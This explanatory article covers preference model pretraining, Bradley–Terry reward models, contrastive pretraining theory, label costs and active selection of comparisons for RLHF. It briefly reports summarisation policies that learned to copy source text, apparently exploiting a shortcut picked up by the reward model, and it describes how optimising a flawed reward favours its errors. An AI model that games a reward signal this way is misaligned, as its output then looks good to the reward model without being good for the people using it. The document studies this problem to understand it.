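# Preference model pretraining and contrastive pretraining of policies and reward models

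## Policies, reward models and the cost of human labels

Preference model pretraining and contrastive pretraining are meant to reduce the number of human judgements needed to fit a neural network to what people want. The developer first trains the network on data that nobody labelled for the purpose, such as forum votes, raw text or video, and then adjusts it using those judgements. This second step is usually reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which can require tens of thousands of judgements for a single system.

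### From demonstrations to rewards

A household robot told to put a cup on a shelf has a policy, which is the network that maps its observations (the camera image and the angles of its joints) to its next action (a small movement of its arm). A language model is also a policy, where the observation is the text so far and the action is the next token, a word or piece of a word.

The simplest way to train a policy is behavioural cloning. For example, a person steers a robot arm through a task fifty times while the developer records each image and the movement that followed it. Supervised training then raises the probability that the policy assigns to the recorded movements.

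This goes wrong when the robot leaves the recorded paths. If the arm drifts two centimetres to the left, the camera shows a scene that appears in none of the fifty recordings. The next movement is then more likely to be wrong too, and the drift grows. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the standard bound. If the policy departs from the demonstrator with probability at most ε per step in the demonstrator's situations, its expected loss over a run of L steps can grow as fast as εL². Roughly, there are L chances to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to L later steps. Corrections in the situations that the policy itself reaches can reduce the growth to εL. Lambert applies this mathematics to language models only as an analogy.

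Fifty good demonstrations also contain little information about degrees of success, such as how much better it is to leave the cup in the middle of the shelf than near the edge. So the developer lets the robot make its own attempts and shows a person two clips at a time. If the cup ends up in the middle of the shelf in clip A and half over the edge in clip B, the person picks A, and that pick is one human label. The developer asks for a comparison rather than a mark out of ten because people can find it hard to score consistently. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) tried absolute scores early on and ran into this problem, while comparisons were almost as useful in synthetic tests.

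The developer uses these picks to train a reward model, a second network that gives any clip a score. Many researchers call it a preference model when its training data are comparisons. Then, during reinforcement learning, the robot attempts the task repeatedly, the reward model scores each attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring movements more probable. The person doesn't need to compare more clips, at least until the policy starts producing attempts unlike any that the reward model has seen.

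### The Bradley–Terry loss

The training data for the reward model contain picks and no scores, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength p, and that a judge prefers item i to item j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Lambert derives the modern form in two steps. Write each strength as e raised to a score r, then divide the top and bottom of the fraction by the first item's strength:

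$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}} = \sigma(r_i-r_j)$$

The function σ is the sigmoid, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to the person's actual pick:

$$L = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$$

Suppose the reward model scores clip A at 1.0 and clip B at 0.2, and the person picks A. The difference is 0.8, so the model gives that pick a probability of 0.69 (the sigmoid of 0.8), and the loss is 0.37. If the person had picked B, the difference would be −0.8, the probability 0.31 and the loss 1.17. The correction to the scores is proportional to the probability the model gave to the clip the person didn't pick, which is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second, so it is more than twice as large when the person picks B.

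The loss depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 101.0 and 100.2 would give the same loss as 1.0 and 0.2. This means a reward model's score for a single clip has no meaning on its own. Ziegler and colleagues therefore rescaled their reward model's scores to have mean 0 and variance 1.

### A pretrained network with one number at the end

Developers usually build the scoring network from one that has already been through pretraining, a long first stage of training on general data, and change its last layer. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes this combination of a base model and a reward head as a standard design.

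Ziegler and colleagues give an early example in language. They started from the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. At each position in a text, GPT-2 computes an internal vector of 1,280 numbers, and its output layer turns that vector into 50,257 scores, one for every token in the vocabulary. The reward head replaces this layer and outputs a single number, a weighted sum of the 1,280 numbers. In the common implementation that Lambert gives, the head uses the vector at the last token, which the network computes after processing the prompt and the whole answer. The head's weights start out random, while the rest of the network is already pretrained, and training on comparisons then adjusts all the weights.

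The first task was to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful or a vividly descriptive style. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the best, so the loss had four terms in the denominator instead of two. When the policy was tuned using 5,000 of these picks, labellers preferred its text to the original model's in 88% of cases for cheerfulness and 86% for descriptiveness. Using 10,000 or 20,000 picks made little difference. The policy trained on two million sampled continuations, so the reward model scored about 400 continuations for every human pick.

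During this stage the policy trained on the reward model's score minus a penalty:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the policy being trained, ρ the original language model, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away from ρ. The penalty keeps the policy's text coherent and close to the kind of text that people compared, where the reward model's scores are most trustworthy.

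Summarising Reddit posts and news articles took far more labels, 60,000, and the resulting policies mostly copied. Sentences taken whole from the source made up 71% of the sentences in the Reddit summaries and 98% in the news summaries. Labellers still preferred these to human-written reference summaries 96% of the time for Reddit and 84% for news. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were checking for copying because it is a fast test of accuracy. If so, the reward model had learned this shortcut along with the labellers' preferences, and more labels of the same kind would not have helped.

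The 5,000 figure is only suggestive evidence that pretraining saves labels. The main experiments vary the number of labels but always put the reward head on the same pretrained network, and measuring a saving would require comparing it with a different starting point. There is a statistical reason to expect a saving, since less has to be learned from the labels when the network already has useful features.

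### Objectives that need no labeller

GPT-2's pretraining used a self-supervised objective, a task whose answers come from the data itself. The network predicts the next token in a text and is then corrected against the actual token. Ordinary text supplies billions of such exercises without human labeling. Recordings of a robot can do the same if the task is, for example, to predict the next camera image.

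A contrastive objective is a self-supervised task of matching. Suppose the developer has three recordings, of a robot shelving a cup, opening a door and folding a towel, and cuts each into a beginning and an ending. An encoder, the part of the network that turns images into features, converts all six pieces into vectors. A similarity function, often the dot product, then scores every beginning against every ending:

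| Beginning | Cup ending | Door ending | Towel ending | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.31 |
| Door | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.49 |
| Towel | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.97 |

The correct matches lie on the diagonal. The other two endings in each row are negatives, and since they come from the other recordings in the same training batch, they cost nothing to collect. The losses in the last column come from InfoNCE, a formula that Aäron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018:

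$$L_i = -\log \frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The score s_ij compares beginning i with ending j, and the temperature τ, set to 1 here, controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. For the cup row, the fraction is 7.39 / (7.39 + 1.65 + 1.00), or 0.74, and minus its logarithm is 0.31. The towel row has the highest loss because the encoder gives the towel's beginning a higher score with the cup's ending than with its own. An encoder that gave every pair the same score would have a loss of log 3, about 1.10, in every row. The batch loss is the average of the three rows, 0.59, and training lowers it by raising the diagonal scores relative to the others.

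To do well at this, an encoder needs features that connect the start of an activity with its end. A reward model may need the same features, but they may also be useless to it. If the three recordings come from three different kitchens, for example, the encoder can match each start with its end by the colour of the wall alone.

With a single negative, InfoNCE reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss, but the correct answer comes from the recording in contrastive pretraining and from a person in preference modeling. Despite its similar name, *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) trains a policy directly on human comparisons, without a reward model.

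### What a label costs

According to Lambert, one human preference costs about $1 or more as of 2026, and sometimes above $10 per prompt, while a judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, but this is not a current price, because it comes from dividing the labour bill of one 2022 dataset, at least $60,000, by its 39,000 to 45,000 samples. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to curate comparisons for reward models, gives a lower estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with fewer than 20 trained annotators working over roughly nine months.

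Specialists cost much more. According to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), recruiters were advertising $400 an hour in October 2026 for attorneys to teach and grade models. The work is broader than picking between two answers, but at that rate, a comparison that took a lawyer five minutes would cost about $33.

Lambert describes a bulk contract for labels worth about $500,000, delivered over six weeks, as a smaller one, and warns that buyers should expect to throw out a good part of the early batches. Labels also become less useful when a team moves to a new model family, because the most useful comparisons are between outputs of the model being trained or a closely related one.

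Little of this data is public. Lambert writes in the textbook that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, Lambert softens this to "very few" and adds that vendors' contracts often restrict release. The closest to this is Nvidia's HelpSteer series. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 samples, each with three to five independent annotations, for a total of well over 100,000 judgements from more than 6,400 people. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), from Meta, released a larger set of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries.

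On price alone, AI labels look hard to beat. Banerjee and colleagues tuned three open language models on human- or AI-labelled comparisons, matching the dollars spent instead of the number of samples. A few hundred dollars of AI-labelled data, at one to two cents a sample, produced most of the available improvement. On general helpfulness, human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it overtook the AI-labelled data for two of the three models. On summarisation it never caught up. However, another language model judged the final outputs, and humans checked that judge on only 50 comparisons per task. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy with little bias, whereas AI labels are consistent but pass systematic biases to models trained on them. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that human effort touched only a couple of percent of the final training pool but drove most of the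 gains. AI labelling is thus an alternative to pretraining on unlabelled data as a way to reduce the need for human labels, and a pretraining method that halves that need is worth less wherever a one-cent AI label would do.

### The pipeline

Methods for language and for robots differ in their data and in their pretraining objectives, but the order of work is mostly the same:

```
unlabelled or weakly labelled data
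(forum votes, edit histories, raw text, video, recorded behaviour)
        ↓
pretraining
(next-token prediction, ranking by votes, contrastive matching, cloning)
        ↓
pretrained network + new reward head
        ↓
fitting on human labels, usually with the Bradley–Terry loss
        ↓
reward model
        ↓
use: choosing training data, training a policy, ranking outputs
```

A weak label is a signal that exists for other reasons and only roughly tracks quality, such as the votes on a forum answer. In preference model pretraining, the second step already consists of comparisons built from weak labels. The same network can also serve as the starting point for the policy, as GPT-2 did for Ziegler and colleagues. Some robot systems pretrain only the policy's encoder and have no reward head.

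Zhong and colleagues list three ways to use a reward model in the last step. It can pick out the best examples for further supervised training, supply the reward in reinforcement learning, or score answers in best-of-N sampling. In best-of-N sampling, the policy needs no further training. It produces N answers to the same prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score.

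## Why pretrained features need fewer labels, and how the saving is measured

If a network's pretrained features already capture what people care about, human labels are needed only to determine how much weight each feature gets. Statistical theory gives a formula for the number of labels this takes, and its conditions show when pretraining won't help.

### Error and the number of features

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, remove the last layer of a pretrained language model and treat the rest as a fixed function φ, which turns a prompt and an answer into d numbers. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of these numbers, with weights θ*, and that people pick between answers as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. Fitting the weights to n comparisons then gives an estimate θ̂ that satisfies,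 with probability at least 1 − δ:

$$\|\hat\theta-\theta^\star\|_{\Sigma_D+\lambda I}\;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}$$

The matrix Σ_D records how the features differed within the compared pairs. When the small positive number λ is negligible, the left side is the typical (root-mean-square) error in the predicted score gap between two answers, over the pairs that people compared. On the right, C is a constant, B is an upper bound on the length of the weight vector, and γ is 1/(2 + e^(−LB) + e^(LB)), where L is an upper bound on the length of the feature vector.

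Ignoring constants, the error scales as the square root of d/n, where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons. For that square root to be 0.1, a head on 20 features needs 2,000 comparisons and a head on 2,000 features needs 200,000. With only 2,000 comparisons, the larger head's error would be ten times the smaller one's. Halving the error for either head takes four times as many labels.

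These figures are useful only as ratios. If LB is 3, 1/γ is about 22, which multiplies the guaranteed label count by nearly 500. By the same formula, GPT-2's 1,280 features would require 128,000 comparisons, yet Ziegler and colleagues got good results for style from 5,000. They trained the whole network, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to their result. Zhu and colleagues also note that the features of meaningful text usually lie on a low-dimensional surface, so the number of directions that matter may be far below 1,280.

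### Comparisons that miss what the policy will do

The bound covers only the kinds of difference that people saw. Suppose a robot's reward depends on how close the cup is to the middle of the shelf and how hard the gripper squeezes it. If the two clips in every pair differ only in the cup's position, people's choices contain no information about squeezing. The reward model can then predict every choice correctly and still have an arbitrary weight on squeezing, and collecting more pairs of this kind doesn't correct it.

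Zhu and colleagues express this as a coverage condition. Their bound on how far a policy falls short of the best one is the error bound above multiplied by a second factor:

$$\left\|(\Sigma_D+\lambda I)^{-1/2}\,\mathbb{E}_s\!\left[\phi(s,\pi^\star(s))-v\right]\right\|_2$$

Here π* is the best policy and v is a reference vector the developer can choose. The factor is large when the best policy's behaviour lies in directions along which the comparisons varied little.

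Even when the data cover the best policy well, the guarantee holds only for a pessimistic policy, which values each course of action by the least favourable weights that still fit the data. A policy that maximises the fitted reward can fail, because a rarely compared action can get too high a score by chance, and maximising favours actions with such errors. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the maximising policy loses at least 0.1 on average for every n above 1, while the pessimistic policy's loss shrinks as one over the square root of n. This result gives a theoretical reason for the penalty that keeps a policy close to the original language model during reinforcement learning.

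### Features that leave something out

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of the features. If people dislike chipped cups and the encoder's features don't distinguish chipped cups from whole ones, no weighting will produce the right reward.

Lin and Mei (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Learning via Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, quantify this for contrastive encoders. They study numerical labels instead of picks, so they measure squared error, which falls in proportion to p/m for p features and m labels, up to a logarithmic factor. Besides the unavoidable noise in the labels, their bound contains two terms that don't shrink as labels accumulate. One depends on the information the encoder loses. The other measures how much the target changes when the developer alters the input during pretraining, for example by cropping an image. Cropping rarely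 changes what animal a photo shows, but it could easily remove the edge of the shelf, which would make this term larger for a target that depends on that edge.

A made-up example shows the effect. The left column of errors below is 0.05 + 20/m, for 20 pretrained features that miss something, and the right column is 2,000/m, for 2,000 raw features that miss nothing:

| Labels | 20 pretrained features | 2,000 raw features |
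|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 2.000 |
| 10,000 | 0.052 | 0.200 |
| 40,000 | 0.051 | 0.050 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.020 |

Pretraining helps a lot at 1,000 labels but hurts at 100,000, so a saving measured at one label count shouldn't be assumed to hold at another. Fine-tuning the encoder along with the head can recover the missing feature, but this means fitting far more than 20 weights from the labels.

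### When contrastive features suit a linear head

In *A Theoretical Analysis of Contrastive Unsupervised Representation Learning*, Arora, Khandeparkar and colleagues (2019) gave conditions under which contrastive training, such as matching the beginnings of recordings to their endings, helps with a different task, such as scoring the recordings. They assume that every item comes from a hidden class, that a matching pair is two independent draws from one class, and that a negative is drawn from a randomly chosen class. For an item x, its match x⁺ and a negative x⁻, the loss depends on f(x)·(f(x⁺) − f(x⁻)), where f is the encoder.

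Now replace f(x⁺) and f(x⁻) by the average features of their classes. The expression becomes a linear classifier, which scores x by its dot product with the difference between two class averages. Because the loss is convex, averaging inside it can only lower it, so the classifier's loss is no higher than the contrastive loss. After a correction for negatives that happen to come from the same class as x, which occurs with probability τ, the result is:

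$$L_{\text{classifier}}(\hat f)\;\le\;\frac{L_{\text{contrastive}}(f)-\tau}{1-\tau}+\frac{\text{Gen}_M}{1-\tau}$$

This holds for every encoder f that the network could represent. The encoder that training finds is f̂, and the last term goes to zero as the number M of unlabelled examples grows. So if some encoder achieves a low contrastive loss, a linear head on the trained encoder will separate the classes well on average.

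The condition can fail even when a perfect encoder exists. In one counterexample, an encoder separates two classes perfectly along one direction but also varies widely along another, irrelevant direction. The dot product includes both directions, so the contrastive loss is lower for a useless encoder that maps everything to zero. Adding negatives can also hurt, because more of them come from the same class as x and training pushes them away from x.

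A more serious problem for reward models is that the theorem is about telling classes apart, such as cup clips from door clips, while a person usually compares two cup clips. Another form of the bound improves when features vary little within a class, so an encoder can improve the bound by discarding the differences that the person is judging. The argument applies to rewards only if the matching pairs share something that people care about, such as the skill of whoever produced them.

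Arora and colleagues also measured a label saving on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Given a tenth of the labels, a contrastive encoder with class averages as its classifier beat a fully supervised network by almost 4 points on the 100-way task, and by 5 points on the average two-way task with 50 labelled samples. However, they formed the matching pairs by drawing two images from the same class, so the "unlabelled" stage already used the class labels. The experiment therefore tests the theory but doesn't show how many labels the method would save a developer who starts with none.

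Later theory drops the independence assumption. *Empirical Evaluation and Theoretical Analysis for Representation Learning* (2022) points out that this assumption fails when a matching pair consists of two altered copies of one image. Lin and Mei do not assume hidden classes, but for a linear head they also require that whatever the encoder discards average to zero given what it keeps. Without this condition, a nonlinear function of the features may predict the target well even if no linear function does.

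The encoder's width also limits which patterns it can represent. The ideal contrastive score for a pair is, up to a scale and an offset, the logarithm of how much more often the two items occur together than they would by chance. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation in Contrastive Representation Learning*, show that the best approximation with D features keeps only the D strongest patterns of co-occurrence. If wall colour is the strongest clue for matching kitchen recordings and a chip in the cup is one of the weakest, a narrow encoder will keep the wall colour and lose the chip.

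### Three measures of the saving

Researchers report the benefit of pretraining as the gain in accuracy at a fixed number of labels, the number of labels needed to reach the same accuracy, or the quality of the final policy. The benefit in a single experiment can look modest on one of these measures and very large on another.

Suppose an ordinary reward model picks the better answer 68% of the time after training on 10,000 labels, and a pretrained one 70%. If the ordinary model gains 2 points each time its labels double, it needs 20,000 labels to match the pretrained one, so pretraining has halved the number of labels needed. If it gains only half a point per doubling, it needs four doublings, or 16 times as many labels. If it has levelled off below 70%, no number of labels is enough, and the saving is infinite. A large saving may therefore mean only that the ordinary model barely improves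 with more labels.

Disagreement between raters also narrows the range of accuracy a reward model can achieve. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated rater, built from human preference data, that gives the same answer twice to the same question only about 62% of the time. Even a perfect reward model would match no more than about 75% of this rater's choices, so going from 70% to 72% would close two fifths of the remaining gap.

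Policy quality can diverge from both label measures, because accuracy is an average over pairs, while a policy is optimised towards the highest-scoring answers. Suppose a reward model ranks answers perfectly, except that it gives an undeserved top score to the 1% of answers with a certain flaw. About 2% of random pairs contain a flawed answer, so accuracy drops by at most 2 points. In best-of-100 sampling, 63% of prompts get at least one flawed answer, and the reward model selects it. A pretraining method that corrected this error would barely change accuracy but would greatly improve the policy. The reverse can also happen. Accuracy and policy quality diverge in an ablation of POLAR, a reward model pretrained on unlabelled text.

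Policy quality is the measure closest to what the developer wants, but it is expensive to measure and depends on the reinforcement learning set-up. A reasonable minimum is to report the preference model's accuracy at several label counts and the quality of at least one policy trained with it.

### What pretraining has to beat

The obvious baseline is the same network with a new head, trained on the same human labels but without the extra pretraining stage. Beating it shows that the stage helped, but the gain could come from the extra computation, and usually extra data, rather than the new objective. A fairer baseline replaces that stage with ordinary pretraining, such as next-token prediction on the same text, using the same amount of computation.

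Measuring the labels saved by contrastive pretraining requires a separate control for data augmentation, especially with images, because many contrastive methods learn by matching cropped or recoloured copies of a picture. As a control, a developer can train the reward model directly on those copies, giving each the original's label. If that works equally well, the augmentation explains the saving and the contrastive objective was unnecessary.

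The last baseline leaves the network unchanged and chooses more informative pairs of answers for people to compare. Most pipelines sample two answers at random, and many such pairs are not worth paying people to label. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks whether a comment is positive or negative. A rater's choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." provides no useful information because the two answers mean the same thing, whereas a choice between "positive" and "Neutral" shows which classification the rater prefers.

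### Choosing which comparisons to ask for

Based on the theory for linear heads, Zhu and colleagues propose asking about the pair whose feature difference is covered worst by past comparisons. For the robot, that would be two clips that differ in how hard the gripper squeezes.

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested rules of this kind on Gemini Nano, a small Google language model. They kept its features fixed and trained ten small reward heads on top. Where the ten heads disagree, the reward is uncertain. For each prompt the language model wrote 100 answers, and the method that worked best, double Thompson sampling, chose two of them:

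1. Pick one head at random and take the answer it scores highest.
2. Pick heads at random again until one has a different top answer, and take that as the second.
3. Ask the rater which is better, and retrain the heads after every 32 questions.

So both answers have some chance of being the best. A rule that instead picked the pair with the most uncertain outcome did well early but fell behind later, possibly because it kept asking about answers already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling matched the results of 30,000 randomly sampled comparisons with about a tenth as many labels. All the methods eventually levelled off, which Dwaracherla and colleagues attribute to the small heads' limited capacity.

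The same team's successor system trains the whole network, a nine-billion-parameter Gemma model, and updates the policy after every 64 labels. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a conventional pipeline that used 200,000. Better questions explain only part of this tenfold gain, because continual updating also beat the conventional pipeline with randomly chosen pairs, helped by a small adjustment that stopped the policy from collapsing late in training. Asghari and colleagues project that one million labels would match a billion in the conventional pipeline. This projection extrapolates the conventional pipeline's curve to 5,000 times more labels than they tested, so it deserves little weight.

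*AERO* (Singhal, Huang and Fayek, 2026), the newest work in this line, chooses prompts as well as answers. Several reward heads each pick the best of 20 answers to a prompt. If the picks are spread out, AERO requests a label. If they mostly coincide, it trains the policy on the heads' predictions instead, but never trains the heads on them, because the heads would then be learning from their own outputs. In tests with up to 30,000 labels on two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, AERO beat the closest earlier active method modestly on one model and clearly on the other. Its lead was larger over online DPO, which trains the policy directly on comparisons between its own randomly sampled answers.

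Gains from selecting which data to annotate vary a lot across studies. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports equal or better results from as little as one sixth of the annotated data, but *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that random selection is hard to beat for online DPO with modern language models. One plausible reason is that a strong model's own answers are already varied and relevant, so a selection rule has less room to improve on them.

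The tenfold results also come from simulated raters. Dwaracherla, Asghari and their colleagues used a larger model's reward scores instead of people to supply the labels and grade the trained policies. In simulated control, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found that no active method beat its random counterpart once the labels came from a real crowd. Nobody has yet shown a tenfold saving from better questions with human raters in these experiments. Such a saving would make a pretraining method that halves the number of labels needed look poor by comparison.

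## Pretraining on forum votes and Wikipedia edits

Forums and wikis already hold millions of judgements about text, in the form of votes and undone edits. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic used these judgements to train language models to tell better text from worse before any fine-tuning on human labels. They called this stage preference model pretraining (PMP). It follows ordinary language-model pretraining and uses millions of weakly labelled pairs, whereas the human-labelled datasets used afterwards typically contain thousands to tens of thousands.

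### Turning votes and edits into pairs

Most of the pairs came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. Readers vote answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. The team gave each answer a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{round}\big(\log_2(1+\text{upvotes})\big) + \begin{cases}1 & \text{if accepted}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Answers with a negative vote total got a score of −1. For each question, the team sampled two answers with different scores and treated the higher-scoring one as the better text. They skipped questions where no two answers had different scores.

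An answer with 12 upvotes scores 4, because the base-2 logarithm of 13 is 3.7, which rounds to 4. An answer with 2 upvotes scores 2, so the two can form a pair. Answers with 100 and 120 upvotes both score 7, so they can't. The logarithm ignores most small differences in votes, which are often due to luck, but the rounding is crude, since an answer with 10 upvotes scores 3 and one with 11 scores 4. Acceptance counts for about as much as doubling the votes. The rule produced 5.8 million training pairs.

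The team collected 1.1 million training pairs from Reddit. Each pair consisted of two comment threads under the same post that differed only in the last comment, and the thread whose last comment had more upvotes counted as the better text. The team used about fifty hand-picked forums, such as askscience and explainlikeimfive, and removed deleted comments and comments by bots. They left out AmItheAsshole, where users judge one another's conduct, because it overlaps with one of the test sets.

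Wikipedia keeps every version of every page, and editors who undo a change sometimes note that they are reverting "suspected vandalism". The team collected 1.4 million pairs of the affected sections before and after such reverts, and treated the restored version as the better text. The vandalised versions contain misleading, false or irrelevant material, so these pairs provide a signal about accuracy that doesn't depend on popularity.

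The team pretrained on each source separately and on all three together, a set they called the Mix. The Mix has 8.3 million pairs, about 70% of them from Stack Exchange.

### The training recipe

The experiments used seven language models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times the size of the one before. All seven had already gone through next-token pretraining on 400 billion tokens. The rest of the recipe is as follows:

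1. Add a reward head that outputs one score at the last token of a text.
2. Append a special end-of-context token to every text, so that the head always reads its score from this token.
3. Train on the weakly labelled pairs for one pass, in batches of 512 pairs with up to 1,024 tokens per text. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, is a tenth of the rate in language-model pretraining.
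4. Fine-tune on the human-labelled pairs, in batches of 32 and at a hundredth of the original learning rate.

The end-of-context token improved accuracy with and without PMP. A few extra words can reverse the meaning of a text. For example, "This command is safe" deserves a different score if it is followed by "only on an empty disk". Without an end marker, the network has to predict whether more text follows while also scoring the text it has.

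The loss in steps 3 and 4 has two parts with equal weight:

$$L = \log\left(1+e^{\,r_{\text{worse}}-r_{\text{better}}}\right) + L_{\text{LM}}(\text{better text})$$

The first part is a slightly different form of the Bradley–Terry loss. The second is the ordinary next-token loss, applied only to the better text of each pair, so the network keeps training as a language model while it learns to score text.

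The additional computation is modest. Even if every text filled all 1,024 tokens, one pass over the Mix would be about 34 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the original pretraining. That figure counts the data after the team doubled it by changing the pairs before training.

### Binarisation

Suppose answer A has 12 upvotes and answer B has 2. The obvious comparison to train on is A over B. Askell and colleagues instead replaced it with two comparisons, in which each answer appears against itself under a different label:

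```
GOOD: A   over   BAD: A
BAD: B    over   GOOD: B
```

If the network scores A at 0.7 after the word GOOD and at 0.1 after BAD, the difference of 0.6 is in the right direction and the preference loss is 0.44. If it scores B at 0.5 after GOOD and 0.2 after BAD, the difference of 0.3 is in the wrong direction and the loss is 0.85. Training then raises B's score after BAD and lowers it after GOOD.

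No comparison includes both A and B, so the network learns to sort texts into good and bad without being directly trained to score them on a common scale. The next-token loss also changes, because the better text in the second comparison is "BAD: B". The recipe as written therefore also trains the network to predict weak answers, but after a label that marks them as weak.

After fine-tuning on 500 pairs, models pretrained on binarised data were on average 5 points more accurate than models pretrained on the original ranked pairs. After fine-tuning on 5,000 pairs, the advantage was 2 points. The advantage varied considerably from test to test.

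The result surprised some of the team because a preference model is supposed to learn a ranking. Earlier experiments in the same paper had also found that training on comparisons worked much better than training the model to imitate good examples when a task had many degrees of quality, such as summarising. Comparisons gave little advantage on tasks with only right and wrong answers, such as writing code that passes or fails its tests.

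They suspected that a network that has learned a detailed ranking has more to unlearn than one that has learned only to tell good from bad. Stack Exchange voters and people who compare summaries value different things, so the network must first undo the parts of the voters' ranking that don't fit the new task.

### A test with 676 symbols

To check this explanation, the team built an artificial task in which they controlled how badly two rankings disagreed. They randomly ranked the 676 two-letter combinations of capital letters. Each "text" was one combination repeated several times, and the better text of a pair was the one whose combination ranked higher. The team fine-tuned all the networks on pairs from this control ranking.

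Before that, each network had been pretrained on a different set. Four sets used scrambled copies of the control ranking, made by swapping random symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times. In a fifth, binarised set, the top half of the control ranking was labelled GOOD and the bottom half BAD. One further network had no preference pretraining.

A rough calculation shows how closely each set agrees with the control ranking:

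| Pretraining set | Symbols moved | Pairs in the control order |
|---|---|---|
| 10 swaps | 3% | 98% |
| 40 swaps | 11% | 93% |
| 160 swaps | 38% | 77% |
| 640 swaps | 85% | 55% |
| Good and bad halves only | none | 75%, guessing within each half |

The network needed more fine-tuning pairs as the ranking became more scrambled, and beyond a certain point preference pretraining was worse than no preference pretraining. The ranking with 640 swaps must be past that point, even though it still orders slightly more than half of all pairs correctly. So a weak label can agree with human judgement more often than chance and still be harmful as pretraining data.

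The good-and-bad set worked about as well as the "moderately" scrambled ranking with 40 swaps. By the calculation above, it orders far fewer pairs but gets none of them wrong. This fits the team's explanation, since missing information apparently hurt performance less than false information. They describe binarisation as a compromise, because the ideal pretraining set closely resembles the final task and a developer usually doesn't have one.

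Because the symbols' ranks are random, learning one symbol's rank doesn't help with another, and the network can only memorise them. This exaggerates the problem, since real answers share features such as clarity and correctness, which can be useful even when two groups weigh them differently. The experiment shows that unlearning a ranking can take a lot of training, but it can't show how much of the 5-point gain on real text comes from avoiding this.

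### Results at 500 and 5,000 pairs

Askell and colleagues fine-tuned on seven datasets and averaged the results:

- Learn to Summarize has pairs of summaries that trained workers ranked. The team's split had 64,000 training pairs.
- HellaSwag asks which continuation of a described event makes the most sense.
- Five sets from the Ethics benchmark cover commonsense morality, duties, justice, virtue, and which of two situations is more pleasant for the person in it.

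With 500 fine-tuning pairs, PMP on the Mix clearly raised average accuracy for models above roughly one billion parameters, but smaller models didn't appear to benefit. With 5,000 pairs, the large models still gained, but less. The threshold is approximate because the team tested models of 810 million and 2.7 billion parameters but none in between.

For the 52-billion-parameter model, PMP's advantage was greatest below about 10,000 pairs. Theory predicts this pattern when pretrained features supply information that would otherwise have to come from labels. PMP often raised final accuracy too, rather than only reducing the number of labels needed.

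Each of the three sources helped on its own, even when it had little in common with the final task. For instance, pretraining on Stack Exchange answers improved the ranking of summaries. Models may also learn much the same thing from each source, since combining summary-ranking models pretrained on Reddit and on Stack Exchange raised accuracy by only about half a point.

How well a model predicted the votes was a poor guide to how much it gained from the pretraining. The largest model did worse on held-out pairs from the pretraining data than the trend across smaller models would suggest, and the team couldn't explain why. It still transferred significantly better than the smaller models.

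The seven-task average is weak evidence about reward models. Only Learn to Summarize consists of people's choices between competing outputs for the same request, the kind of label RLHF uses. Five of the seven tasks come from one benchmark, and in three of those a model scores only if it answers a whole group of questions correctly, so a point there isn't comparable to a point of pairwise accuracy. The team also did not train a policy with these preference models. They expected reinforcement learning to improve roughly in step with preference modelling, but left testing this to later work.

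### Why the preference loss needs a language-modelling loss

The second part of the loss was essential. Askell and colleagues pretrained on Reddit pairs in three ways and compared each with no extra pretraining. They used the same fine-tuning in all four cases, with both losses.

Pretraining with only the next-token loss, on the better text of each pair, made little difference. This is close to the fairest baseline for PMP, which would be extra language modelling on all the same data. The benefit of PMP therefore doesn't come simply from training on more Reddit text.

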